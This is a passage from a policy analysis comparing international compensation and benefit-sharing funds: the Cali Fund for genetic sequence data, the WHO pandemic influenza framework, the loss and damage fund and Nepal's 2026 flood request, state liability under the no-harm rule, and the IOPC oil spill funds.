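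The conference president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the rates at 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent and did not make them compulsory. It set up a working group, subject to funding, to report to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. It also invited governments and others to say what "direct and indirect use" of sequences means, which would help settle whether a company that uses a model like Evo 2 is expected to pay.

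The draft also offered something to both sides of the argument about paying twice. It let the steering committee start issuing annual certificates on a trial basis, and it asked countries what they would need to do to give the certificates legal force at home. But its opening lines preserved national access laws, so drug companies still lacked the guarantee they wanted.

Another passage included a request to study charging by product or service instead of by company. A drug company might then pay only on medicines that sequence data helped to develop. The food company that used sequences once would find this fairer, but someone would have to decide which products count, which the common fund was meant to avoid.

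The fund could pay out money before 2028 only if it reached $150 million. That is more than 20,000 times what it had received by late October, though 75 companies like the one in the example could contribute that much in a year. The interim formula would distribute 70 per cent of the countries' half by a biodiversity index, 20 per cent in equal shares and 10 per cent according to income. It did not take into account where the sequences came from.

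The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) listed nearly $2 billion in new funding for nature and did not mention the Cali Fund. Much of the new money came through the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries. The GEF's latest four-year funding round had reached nearly $4.4 billion, according to its *UN Biodiversity Conference gets finance boost for action on nature*.

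Governments also give to the GEF voluntarily, so the fact that payments to the Cali Fund are voluntary cannot fully explain why it is empty. GEF donors negotiate their contributions in the same round, and each can see what the others are offering. A government that gives nothing has to explain itself to governments it deals with regularly. A cosmetics company decides alone whether to pay the Cali Fund, and hardly anyone notices if it declines.

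### Influenza: no payment, no virus

Companies pay into a common fund for flu. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a network of laboratories that collects flu viruses from around the world and supplies vaccine makers with suitable strains. They need new strains regularly because the virus keeps changing.

In early 2007 Indonesia revealed that it had stopped sending the network samples of H5N1 bird flu, which was killing people there. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia expected its people to be unable to afford it. The refusal alarmed rich countries, because without samples nobody could track the virus or prepare an effective vaccine. After four years of talks, governments adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

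Companies contribute in two ways. Flu vaccine, drug and test makers that use the network together pay half of its estimated running costs of $56.5 million, or about $28 million a year, which they divide largely according to their flu sales. A company that wants a virus with pandemic potential also has to sign a contract with the WHO. A vaccine maker chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic, or reserving 10 per cent for the WHO at an affordable price.

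Companies have paid most of what the WHO has asked for, well over $200 million since 2012. The framework is a decision by governments, not a treaty, and has no more power over companies than the Cali decision does. The contracts bind the companies, which sign them because they want the virus. The charge is also easy to work out, since flu products are a clear category and only a few dozen companies make them. Much of the money pays for better flu surveillance in poorer countries, which is useful to the companies too.

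Genetic sequences threaten this arrangement too, because the framework's contracts cover physical viruses. In 2013, after Chinese scientists shared the sequence of a new bird flu, H7N9, researchers at Novartis and their partners used it to build a vaccine virus within days, without waiting for a sample. A company that can do this has less need to sign a contract to get samples.

### The pandemic agreement

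Governments tried to close that gap in the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. It calls for a system that covers both samples and sequences of any pathogen that could cause a pandemic. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO. They would donate at least half of that and provide the rest at affordable prices. They would also pay an annual sum.

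The Assembly left the details to an annex, which it aimed to finish by its May 2026 meeting. Manufacturers owe nothing under the Agreement yet, because it cannot open for signature without the annex and takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it.

The hardest question in the talks on the annex was what users must do before downloading a sequence. Many developing countries wanted users to identify themselves and accept terms first. Richer countries and many scientists feared that this would slow research during an outbreak. In January 2020 Chinese scientists put the sequence of the new coronavirus on an open website, and vaccine makers started work almost at once.

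Both sides have a strong case. A login and a short set of terms would take an honest researcher a few minutes, and GISAID, the database most scientists use for flu sequences, already requires them. But terms bind only those who accept them, and anyone who has the sequence can pass it on. Such a system could probably hold large manufacturers to its terms more easily than it could hold everyone else, because they have reputations and regulators to think about, and they are also the ones with vaccines to give.

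### The high seas treaty: states pay

The 2023 treaty on life in the high seas, which entered into force in January 2026, gets its money from a different source. It covers genetic resources from the ocean beyond national waters, together with their sequences. No country can sign a contract as the provider of a sponge from the middle of the Pacific, so a common fund was the obvious choice from the start.

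For now, developed countries that join the treaty must pay into the fund every year, but the companies that use the resources do not have to. Each developed country's payment equals half of its contribution to the treaty's ordinary budget, so a country that contributes $400,000 to the budget would pay another $200,000 into the fund.

The sums are small, and taxpayers provide them even if a drug company makes the profit. In that respect the scheme resembles aid, although a party cannot lawfully stop paying just because its government has changed. The advantage is that everyone knows who owes what, and nobody has to define what counts as "indirect use" of a sponge.

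The parties can later add charges on companies, such as a payment when a product goes on sale. Any party may then delay the new rules for itself for up to four years. The United States has signed the treaty but has not ratified it, so it does not have to pay.

### What could fill the Cali Fund

The Cali Fund cannot easily copy the flu framework, because the parties to the Convention chose to keep sequences free for everyone. Withholding them would also be difficult, since one of the three main databases is in the United States, which is not a party. Requiring a login on the European and Japanese databases would mostly send users to the American one, which holds the same records.

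The parties could still make payment compulsory by law, and not all 196 would need to act. By Makowska-Curran's figures, companies in ten countries account for 73.7 per cent of what the fund would receive with full participation. If those ten governments required payment, as they do with ordinary taxes, the fund could raise about $2.7 billion a year. Companies there could no longer object that their domestic competitors paid nothing, though they could still object that competitors in the United States did not have to pay.

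Each of the ten would collect money from its own companies mainly for other countries to spend. The cost is modest for the company with $2 billion in revenue, but so far no government has been willing to go first.

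## Payment without admitted liability: the loss and damage fund

Governments can decline to pay for climate losses, just as companies can decline to pay the Cali Fund. The rich countries that would pay the most wanted to keep payment voluntary because they feared that an obligatory payment would look like an admission of guilt. The countries most at risk had first asked for something much stricter.

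### From an insurance pool to a fund

In December 1991, while governments were drafting the UN climate convention, Vanuatu proposed an international insurance pool on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States, a bloc of countries threatened by rising seas. The pool would have compensated island and low-lying states for land and property lost to the sea. Industrialized countries would have paid all the premiums, with half the total divided by each country's share of the group's national income and half by its share of the group's carbon dioxide emissions. A country with 30 per cent of the income and 40 per cent of the emissions would have paid 35 per cent of the total.

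Each island state would have agreed with the pool beforehand on the value of what it stood to lose. It could have claimed once the sea had risen by an agreed amount. The islands took the idea of a two-part formula from a 1963 European treaty on nuclear accidents, which shares costs among countries according to their national income and reactor capacity.

Governments accepted neither the proposal's levy base nor its trigger. The 1992 convention mentions insurance only as one thing to consider in helping vulnerable countries. Nauru, Tuvalu and a few other Pacific states declared when they signed it that they were not giving up any rights under international law over harm from climate change.

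For the next fifteen years, governments negotiated mostly about cutting emissions and, later, about adapting to climate change. In November 2013 their annual conference opened in Warsaw three days after Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines, killing more than 6,000 people. Developing countries wanted a body that could provide money, but the conference created the Warsaw International Mechanism, a committee with no money to distribute. It gathers knowledge, coordinates other organisations and encourages support.

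The 2015 Paris Agreement gave loss and damage its own article, Article 8. It recognises the importance of dealing with such harm and asks countries to cooperate on matters such as early warning and insurance. As a condition of US acceptance, governments agreed in the decision accompanying the treaty that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, said that Congress would never accept an agreement that created a legal remedy.

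Developing countries asked again for a finance facility at the Glasgow conference in 2021, but governments agreed only to hold three years of discussions. In the summer of 2022, floods in Pakistan caused about $30 billion in damage and economic losses. Pakistan, which was chairing the Group of 77, led the demand for a fund at that November's conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. Governments put the subject on the agenda only after agreeing that the outcome would not involve liability or compensation. The European Union dropped its opposition near the end of the conference, the United States followed, and the delegates agreed to create the fund.

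A 24-member committee spent 2023 working out the details. Developing countries did not want the World Bank to host the fund, partly because the United States is the bank's largest shareholder, but they eventually accepted it for the interim period. The Dubai conference adopted the committee's text on its first day, 30 November 2023, and repeated that the arrangements do not involve liability or compensation. Elizabeth Thompson, a member of the fund's Board, recalled that for years people had treated loss and damage "as something impossible", according to Devex's *Inside the loss and damage fund's first year and what comes next*.

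### The case for giving up liability

Developing countries got the loss and damage fund by agreeing that no country would have to admit liability. The argument for this exchange has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Countries hit by disasters need money soon.
2. Lawsuits against polluting states would bring them little, and late.
3. Rich states will not pay into a fund if payment could count as an admission of liability.
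4. Once they are safe from that, they will pay more than lawsuits would have produced.
5. Countries that accept the money keep whatever legal claims they already had.
6. So vulnerable countries should accept a fund without liability.

Few people dispute that the money is urgently needed or that lawsuits are slow. An international court can usually hear a case against a state only if that state has consented, and no court has yet ordered one state to pay another for climate damage.

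There is also good evidence that rich states would have refused to admit liability. Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a press release from a campaign for larger contributions, cites research that puts economic loss and damage in developing countries at around $400 billion a year by 2030. The United States has produced about a quarter of the carbon dioxide ever emitted from fossil fuels. If it had to cover a quarter of the losses, it would owe $100 billion a year, more than its foreign aid budget in 2023. Companies facing a fund for harm from AI might fear a similarly open-ended bill.

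But fear of liability does not fully explain the reluctance to pay. In July 2026, long after governments had excluded liability, the Board debated whether it should be "encouraging" or "urging" new contributions. Members from developed countries objected to the stronger word and rejected a pledging event for that year, according to Hong (2026), in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role*. The simpler explanation is that these governments did not want to pay much more, although a lawyer for a rich state might answer that repeated urging could one day help someone argue that the payments are a duty.

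Hong writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, and also spoke for environmental organisations at the meeting. The Board negotiated this decision behind closed doors, so the account of who wanted which wording comes from one side.

Vulnerable countries seem to have kept their legal claims. The sentence agreed in Paris concerns only Article 8 and does not mention the general rules of international law on harm one state causes another. When Nauru ratified the Paris Agreement, it declared that the sentence did not stop it from raising liability and compensation. The International Court of Justice relied on those general rules in its 2025 opinion on climate change.

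This helps the claimants, but rich states gained very little protection by paying. Drug companies had a similar complaint about the Cali Fund. A government that could still face a lawsuit after paying has less reason to pay generously. An exchange that better preserves vulnerable countries' legal claims therefore seems less likely to raise a lot of money.

Lawsuits between states have produced no money, so in a narrow sense rich states have already paid more through the fund than they would have through lawsuits. Critics instead compare the fund with the losses and with the compulsory payments that the islands proposed in 1991. They object that voluntary contributions will be small, because each government can leave the cost to others, and unreliable, because nobody can enforce them. The fund has now operated long enough to test this objection.

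### Who pays, who decides and who can apply

In Dubai, governments urged developed countries to continue providing support and encouraged others to give voluntarily. In practice, "developed countries" means those the 1992 convention listed as rich, such as the United States, Japan and the countries of Western Europe. China, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list, but the Emirates, as host of the conference, pledged $100 million, the same as Germany. The United States, which has since left the Board, pledged $17.5 million.

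Many developing countries and campaigners say that rich countries have a legal duty to pay. Palmuu (2026), in *Loss & Damage Fund*, another report for Third World Network, quotes environmental groups that say Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement and Article 4.3 of the convention state this duty "unambiguously". The wording is less clear than that, because Article 9.1 obliges developed countries to help pay for cutting emissions and adapting but does not mention loss and damage. The best reply is that the fund is part of the convention's financial mechanism, as the UNFCCC confirms, and developed countries have duties under the convention to finance developing countries. Saudi Arabia, one of the world's largest oil exporters, has been pressing the same case on the Board, and would not be obliged to pay under this reading.

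The Board has 26 members, 12 from developed countries and 14 from developing countries. It decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a four-fifths majority. With all members present, a four-fifths majority is 21 votes, so either group can block a decision.

The fund is for "particularly vulnerable" developing countries, but governments have never agreed on a list of them. Nearly any developing country can therefore apply, and the Board has to choose among them by other means.

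In 2025 the Board adopted rules for a start-up phase, the Barbados Implementation Modalities, which set aside $250 million for 2025 and 2026. Members from rich countries had cut this from around $300 million, according to Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund*. A UNFCCC overview gives the main terms:

- Each request can be for $5 million to $20 million, as a grant.
- At least half of the money must go to small island states and the least developed countries.
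- Countries could apply from 15 December 2025 to 15 June 2026.
- The fund can pay money directly into a government's budget, which no other multilateral climate fund had offered.

Grants help countries that would otherwise have to borrow after a disaster and repay while still rebuilding. The minimum share for island and least developed states keeps them from losing out to larger countries, which have more officials and can write applications faster. The ceiling on each request spreads the money among more countries, but it leaves the size of a grant with little relation to the size of the loss. A country that lost $30 million and one that lost $5 billion could each receive at most $20 million per request.

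### Pledges and cash

Governments pledged $661 million in Dubai. By May 2026, two and a half years later, the total had grown by only about a quarter, to $822 million from 27 contributors, according to the Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action*.

| | Pledged | Paid in | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | almost $800m | $321m | about 40% |
| May 2026 | $822m | $456m | 55% |

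To turn a pledge into cash, a government signs an agreement with the World Bank and then pays, sometimes in instalments. According to Palmuu, on 7 July 2026 governments had not yet signed agreements for $197 million of their pledges, and had signed agreements for another $128 million but not yet paid it. The Bank expected to receive about $48 million in 2026, $55 million in 2027 and $26 million in 2028. Some of the money promised in 2023 may therefore arrive five years later or not at all.

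The $474 million available to the fund in July included nearly $27 million in promissory notes, which are written promises to pay on request. The Bank told the Board that such notes are legally binding and as good as cash. Richard Sherman, a South African member, was more cautious because Britain had recently halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund, a larger fund for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. Exchange rate changes had also cost the loss and damage fund about $6 million because some donors pledge in their own currencies.

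Late and uncertain payment is a problem even if every donor pays in the end. As Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap* reported, Board members from developing countries complained in July 2025 that they could not plan properly without knowing when the money would come. The Board's two co-chairs warned in a paper that the fund could run out of capital by the end of 2027. Climate Funds Update expected the first full fundraising round in 2027 at the earliest and saw a risk that the fund would remain largely empty.

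The critics were right that voluntary contributions would be small. Pledges since 2023 total about 0.2 per cent of the $400 billion that developing countries may lose in a single year. The critics were only partly right that the money would be unreliable, because most of it has arrived, though slowly, and the largest cut that worried Board members was to a different fund. The Cali Fund, whose potential donors are companies, has a worse record.

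### What countries asked for

By 29 June 2026 the fund had 176 requests in its pipeline, totaling $2.8 billion, according to the pipeline report that Hong quotes. The average request was for $15.9 million, close to the ceiling. With $250 million, the fund could pay for about 16 requests of that size.

The number of requests is a better measure of demand than of need. Countries knew the maximum they could request, so most had no reason to ask for much less. Still, 176 applications in six months to a fund that had never paid anyone make it hard to argue that poor countries could not use the money.

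The fund's staff had finished processing four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, before the Board met in Manila from 8 to 10 July. The requests were worth $77.4 million, plus $6 million in fees for the organisations overseeing the projects. The Board did not consider them and instead asked the staff to prepare a "starter package" with different kinds of projects and ways of delivering money. It added $92 million to the start-up phase, plus $8 million for fees, and moved its next meeting from October to 15–18 December to leave time for the work.

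Delay does harm, but the Board had a reason for it. Approving requests in the order the staff finished them would favour countries with experienced officials, which was the problem the 50 per cent floor was meant to reduce. Ali Tauqeer Sheikh of Pakistan argued that a request filed minutes before the June deadline deserved the same treatment as one filed in April. Ruleta Camacho-Thomas of Antigua and Barbuda thought choosing a first package was itself unfair, because Board members would be approving some projects before they had seen the rest. She blamed the shortage of money. According to Hong, developed countries wanted to postpone approvals until the meeting after next, and developing countries refused.

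The extra money brought the start-up phase to $342 million, enough to fund about 21 requests of average size, or one in eight. The least developed countries had submitted 62 requests. Adao Soares Barbosa of Timor-Leste hoped each of these countries could have at least one approved, but there are more than 40 of them, and one average grant for each would cost over $600 million.

According to figures in Palmuu's article, the fund had $196.5 million uncommitted before the meeting and allocated $100 million at it, which leaves about $96 million for new commitments. Yet Palmuu writes in the same article that the decision would leave less than a million dollars.

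The Board also has to settle a dispute with the World Bank before it can pay some of the grants. Many developing countries want the money to go directly to their own ministries or national agencies, not through a UN agency or development bank. Under its agreement with the Bank, the Board can allow this only after judging that an agency's standards for handling money and avoiding harm are equivalent to those of the big development banks. The Bank must be satisfied with the process for judging this, and Hong reports that it is not satisfied with the one the Board has adopted.

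The problem has already delayed a small programme to help countries prepare applications. Sherman suggested that the Board's co-chairs sign those agreements themselves, which would avoid the Bank's test. Members from the European Union and France objected, and the Board suspended the item. The Bank's caution protects donors' money from misuse, and donors who trust the checks may give more. But the governments of poorer countries reluctantly agreed to let the World Bank host the fund, partly because they expected this kind of trouble.

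### Nepal's appeal

On 26 August 2026, ice and rock broke off a mountain in the Himalayas and sent floods and debris down valleys in Tibet and Nepal. In early September, about 1,300 people were known to have died and more than 5,000 were missing, according to Drilled's *Nepal Floods Put Climate Loss and Damage Fund to the Test*. Scientists attributed the collapse largely to warming, which has melted permafrost and shrunk glaciers. About 900 of the missing worked on hydropower projects, and the disaster has drawn attention to how governments assess dams and tunnels before building them.

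In a lawsuit, both facts would matter. A defendant would argue that decisions about where to build caused part of the loss. The court would have to separate that part from the effects of warming, then divide the rest among the world's emitters. The fund required Nepal to show only that it was vulnerable and that a climate disaster had hurt it.

Nepal wrote to the fund on 31 August. Two days later, Board members from Africa, the Asia-Pacific region and the least developed countries asked for an emergency meeting. The co-chairs answered that they were working on the request "as rapidly as possible" and recommended using the fund's existing rules, as The Kathmandu Post's *Climate loss and damage fund moves to consider urgent support for Nepal* (2026) reported. But those rules had no procedure for emergencies, and the application period had closed in June.

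The Board held its first extraordinary meeting on 22 October, 52 days after Nepal's letter. It set aside $20 million, plus $1.6 million for oversight, and agreed to let Nepal apply outside the usual period. Co-chair Camila Minerva Rodriguez Tavarez called the outcome "truly historic", according to The New Indian Express' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026).

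Harjeet Singh, who leads the Fill The Fund campaign, said that developed countries had insisted that the decision set no precedent. Awale's *Not the best climate for climate finance*, in the Nepali Times, also describes them as reluctant. Nepal's government estimated that it needed at least $4.71 billion to recover and rebuild, so the $20 million would cover about 0.4 per cent of that. The Kathmandu Post's *After Nepal's recent disaster, it wants to test whether COP31 can deliver* (2026) reports that the government was meanwhile borrowing to rebuild.

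News reports disagree about what Nepal has been granted. In September, *Nepal secures $20 million from Loss and Damage Fund* (Giri, 2026) quoted Maheshwar Dhakal, an alternate Board member, as saying that Nepal had received confirmation of $20 million for a request made before the flood. The Board cannot have approved that grant, because it considered no requests in July and had not met since. Giri also reports that the fund had asked a Nepali agency to respond to reviewers' comments, so the request was probably still under review. Awale describes the October money as a provisionally approved grant, while CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026) calls it the fund's first funding decision.

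At the Antalya conference in November, governments adopted a decision welcoming the Board's choice to "provisionally set aside" $21.6 million to test a way of accepting a late request. Nepal still has to submit that request, and the Board has to approve it.

The fund had not paid any country by 27 October, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal's historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026). During the Antalya talks, New Zealand's delegates still described the approval of the first requests as upcoming. *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026), a summary carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists on 30 November, reported that countries struck by disasters were still waiting. The Board could approve its first grants at the December meeting.

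Nepal did not have to prove who had caused the flood, but it still waited more than seven weeks for a decision to reserve money, because the fund had no emergency procedure and both halves of the Board had to agree. Speed was supposed to be one advantage of leaving liability out. The fund was faster than a court, which would have taken years, but people who had lost their homes in August needed help within days.

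### The dispute over rapid payment

Developing countries sought an emergency procedure in Antalya. It began as a passage in an early draft, under which the Board would prioritize rapid payment and consider triggers for releasing money after an extreme event. China wanted a deadline so that the next disaster would not require another extraordinary meeting. It also asked whether the Board would judge requests written during an emergency by the same standards as other requests.

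The European Union, Canada, Britain and New Zealand thought the conference should give the Board no new guidance. Hong reports that New Zealand called guidance premature before the fund had approved any requests, and that the EU objected to "micro-managing" the Board. The final text encourages the Board, when it designs the fund's permanent rules, to learn from its experience so far, including the October meeting.

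Payment triggers have already been tested, which weakens the case for waiting. Within about a week of Hurricane Melissa hitting Jamaica in October 2025, a Caribbean insurance pool announced a payment of about $71 million to the government. It could act quickly because the policy pays when estimates of wind, storm surge and losses pass a level set in advance, without anyone inspecting damaged houses. Jamaica's request to the loss and damage fund was one of the four that the Board left undecided in July 2026.

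Jamaica had paid premiums for that policy, though, and triggers work better for some disasters than for others. Insurers can use long records of Caribbean hurricanes to calculate a price. Glacier collapses are much harder to predict, and a rainfall trigger might have missed Nepal's flood. Gradual harm such as sea level rise doesn't need payment within days, but it could have its own trigger, as the island states proposed in 1991.

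A simpler procedure would let the fund's staff release a limited sum, perhaps $5 million, as soon as a vulnerable government declared an emergency, and leave larger grants to the Board. This would help with the first weeks of a disaster without settling how much the fund should eventually pay. Because the fund would pay before anyone had counted the damage, some money would go to disasters that turned out smaller than they first looked.

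Rapid payment also needs a reserve. Developing countries wanted the conference to ask rich countries for substantial new grants, but the final text does not even mention the importance of adequate and predictable resources. Based on the July figures, the fund would have about $75 million left to commit after setting aside Nepal's money, enough for three more responses of the same size.

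## Compensation backed by liability

Nepal could ask the loss and damage fund for help, but it had no right to any. Other regimes give victims of cross-border damage a legal claim against someone. The most successful covers oil spills from tankers. Its International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds have paid £823 million since 1978, according to their *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Governments built that system because the general law on cross-border harm, which dates from a dispute over a smelter, gives victims little practical help.

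### The duty not to harm a neighbour

In the 1920s a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley, where it damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The farmers had trouble suing, because Washington's courts had no power over the smelter and British Columbia's did not hear claims about land abroad. The two governments took over the dispute. In a 1935 treaty, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage up to the start of 1932 and to let a tribunal decide the rest.

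The tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it restricted the smelter's emissions and stated the principle that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if "clear and convincing evidence" proves the injury. Canada paid for what a private company had done. Few cases since have been as easy, because this one involved a single large smelter in a narrow valley and a government that had agreed in advance to accept the result.

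The principle grew into the no-harm rule, which requires states to take care that activities under their control do not cause significant damage elsewhere. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the rule to greenhouse gases. According to the text in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the duty binds every state, including those outside the climate treaties. The United States will therefore still owe it after leaving the UNFCCC.

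However, a state breaks the rule only if it failed to take the measures in its power to prevent the harm, such as regulating its companies. This is close to an ordinary fault rule. If the upstream government had properly inspected the copper mine's dam and the dam burst anyway, the government would owe the fishing families nothing.

The Court held that a claimant must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between a state's wrongful act and the damage. It rejected both some governments' argument that nobody could prove which state's emissions had caused a particular loss and others' argument that the link should be presumed. A claimant must link the flood or drought to climate change, which scientists can often do, and then link the damage to what a particular state did wrong.

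The judges noted that researchers can calculate each state's share of emissions, and that an injured state may sue one wrongdoer without suing the others. But a state's share of emissions is not its share of the blame, because the wrong is the failure to take proper measures, not the emissions. A court would still have to decide how much smaller the harm would have been if the defendant had acted lawfully.

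A state that proved all this could claim full reparation, which might mean rebuilding roads, restoring ecosystems or paying money. If nobody could calculate the loss exactly, a court could in exceptional cases award a lump sum. The opinion is not binding and does not name any state that owes money. Earlier awards give little reason to expect large sums. The Court took its test for causation from a case in which Nicaragua had dug channels through a Costa Rican wetland. Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million, and in 2018 the Court awarded it less than $380,000.

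### Who pays when a tanker spills oil

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker carrying about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil, hit rocks off Cornwall. It flew the Liberian flag and belonged to a company registered in Bermuda. Britain reached the owner only by having a sister ship arrested when it called at Singapore. In 1969 the owner paid £3 million, which Britain and France shared. Governments responded with two treaties, the Civil Liability Convention of 1969 and the Fund Convention of 1971, and later replaced both with 1992 versions.

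The Civil Liability Convention makes the tanker's registered owner strictly liable, with a few exceptions such as an act of war or deliberate sabotage by someone else. Victims cannot sue the crew, the pilot or the company that hired the ship, unless that person caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. Victims therefore have an obvious party to sue, and only that party needs insurance.

Any ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance, and member states must check that tankers using their ports are insured, whatever flag they fly. Victims can sue the insurer directly in the courts of the country where the damage happened, and courts in the other member states must enforce the judgment. A Korean oyster farmer can therefore sue in Korea even if the shipowner has never been there.

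In exchange for strict liability, owners got a cap on their liability that depends on the size of the ship. The cap is 4.51 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR) for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume. The SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account and was worth slightly more than a pound at the end of 2024. The cap rises by 631 SDR for each additional unit of tonnage, up to 89.77 million SDR for a ship over 140,000. An owner loses the cap only by causing the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result.

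When the owner's money runs out, the 1992 Fund pays. It raises the total available to 203 million SDR for each spill, or about £211 million at the end of 2024, according to IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Financial Review 2024* (2026). The money comes from companies, mostly refiners, that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member state. There are over 420 of them, according to IOPC Funds (2023). An optional third tier, the Supplementary Fund, raises the total to 750 million SDR, and 34 of the 1992 Fund's 123 members have joined it.

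Suppose a spill causes 500 million SDR of damage. The table shows who pays, in millions of SDR.

| | Tanker over 140,000 | Tanker of 50,000 | Tanker over 140,000, third tier applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and insurer | 89.77 | 32.9 | 89.77 |
| 1992 Fund | 113.23 | 170.1 | 113.23 |
| Supplementary Fund | – | – | 297 |
| Total paid | 203 | 203 | 500 |
| Share of each claim paid | 41% | 41% | 100% |

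Without the third tier, each claimant receives about 41 per cent of their proven loss. If the tanker is smaller, victims receive the same amount, but the oil receivers pay more of it. If the damage came to a billion SDR, even victims in a country with the third tier would receive only three-quarters of their losses.

The receivers can easily afford their part. In November 2025 governments set levies of £34.5 million, or about 2.4 pence a tonne if spread over the 1.43 billion tonnes that members received in 2024. That is well under 0.01% of the price of oil. A spill that used up the 1992 Fund's whole share in the first column would cost receivers about 8 pence a tonne.

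Contributors have paid 98 per cent of what they owed. Reporting by governments is weaker. They have to report how much oil each company receives, and at the end of 2025, 30 members had reports outstanding. When a government's reports or its companies' payments are two years late, the Fund delays paying that government's own claims but still pays fishers and hotel owners in the same country.

### Twelve years in Korea

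The worked example is close to a real case. On 7 December 2007 a crane barge hit the *Hebei Spirit*, a tanker of 146,848 gross tonnage anchored off the west coast of South Korea, and about 10,900 tonnes of crude oil escaped. *Current IOPC Fund Issues* notes that Korea had not yet joined the third tier. The limit was therefore 203 million SDR, which the Fund fixed at 321.6 billion won.

IOPC Funds' *Hebei Spirit* (2019) reports that people and businesses filed 127,483 claims worth 4,227 billion won. In January 2013 a Korean court accepted about half of them, worth 738 billion won. The available compensation would have covered 44 per cent of that amount. After appeals the total fell to 432.9 billion won (about £295 million), of which the compensation covered 74 per cent.

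Claimants thus won only a tenth of what they asked for. Some had surely exaggerated, but many small fishers keep no accounts to prove their losses. *A Comparative Analysis of Major Oil Spill Compensation Systems* (Cho and Mok, 2008) lists slow assessment and poor claimants' difficulty in proving losses among the system's limits. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims must still prove what they lost.

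Victims did not have to accept 74 per cent, because under a special law of 2008 the Korean state paid accepted claims in full and then recovered what it could. While the total was uncertain, the Fund reimbursed the state at only 60 per cent, to avoid paying early claimants too much and leaving too little for the rest. The courts closed the case in September 2019, nearly twelve years after the spill. Cho and Mok found that France and Spain had also passed special laws to get round the limits of the system.

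The barge's operator, Samsung Heavy Industries, could also limit its liability under a separate rule, to 5.6 billion won, or about 1.3 per cent of the accepted losses. The tanker's insurer paid 139.4 billion won, although the tanker was at anchor when the barge hit it. This arrangement is hard on the tanker's owner, but victims did not have to take part in a dispute about seamanship.

Spain fared much worse after the *Prestige* sank in November 2002 and spilled about 63,200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The limit was lower then, and governments did not adopt the third tier until the following May. IOPC Funds' *Prestige* (2022) reports that Spanish courts awarded €1,439 million, against a limit of €171.5 million. Claimants in the Spanish case received 15.22 per cent from the scheme. Small claimants in France received 30 per cent, because the French government ranked its own claim last.

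The Fund and France also sued the American company that had certified the ship as sound. In 2025, 23 years after the sinking, both appealed a judgment in that litigation, according to IOPC Funds (2025).

Compensation works better for smaller spills. The *Princess Empress*, a tanker of 508 gross tonnage, sank off the Philippines in February 2023. By the end of 2025 the Fund had paid 2.4 billion pesos (about £30 million) on 36,873 of the 40,842 claims. Most claims came from fishing communities. The loss and damage fund, which governments agreed to create three months before the tanker sank, had not paid anyone by late October 2026.

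### Ships without insurance

In February 2024 a barge called the *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and spilled thousands of tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and investigators have not established who owned it or where it was registered. Angolan authorities arrested the tug that had been towing it, but the tug escaped. The Fund has nevertheless paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars, or $6.5 million. Trinidad and Tobago is one of 38 members whose companies received no contributing oil in 2024, so oil companies in other countries are paying for the damage.

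The system may fail in a case in Oman. The *Caroline Bezengi*, an internationally sanctioned tanker carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian oil, lost power after an apparent explosion off Yemen on 8 June 2026 and ran aground on an Omani island on 30 June. By 12 August oil was reaching the mainland, according to MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026). The ship was carrying roughly ten times as much oil as the *Hebei Spirit* spilled.

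In late August nobody had officially established the cause, though security sources and Greenpeace suspected a mine, according to FleetLeaks' *Shadow Fleet's Dark Legacy* (2026). If it was peacetime sabotage, the owner can escape liability but the Fund must still pay. If the Fund can prove an act of war, it owes nothing either. Even if the Fund pays, compensation is limited to 203 million SDR because Oman has not joined the third tier.

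Sanctioned ships often carry insurance that nobody can trace or collect on. The Funds' director has repeatedly warned governments about these ships, most recently in IOPC Funds' *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026). When an uninsured ship spills oil, the oil receivers pay the owner's share of the bill. They could tolerate a few such cases at these prices, but they agreed to back up the shipowners' insurance rather than replace it.

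### A satellite in northern Canada

The 1972 Space Liability Convention puts the duty to pay on governments. A state that launches a space object is strictly liable, with no cap, for damage the object causes on the ground. This is stricter than the rule for tankers, but the treaty does not require insurance and has no fund. The injured state claims through diplomatic channels. If talks fail, either side can ask for a claims commission, whose decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that.

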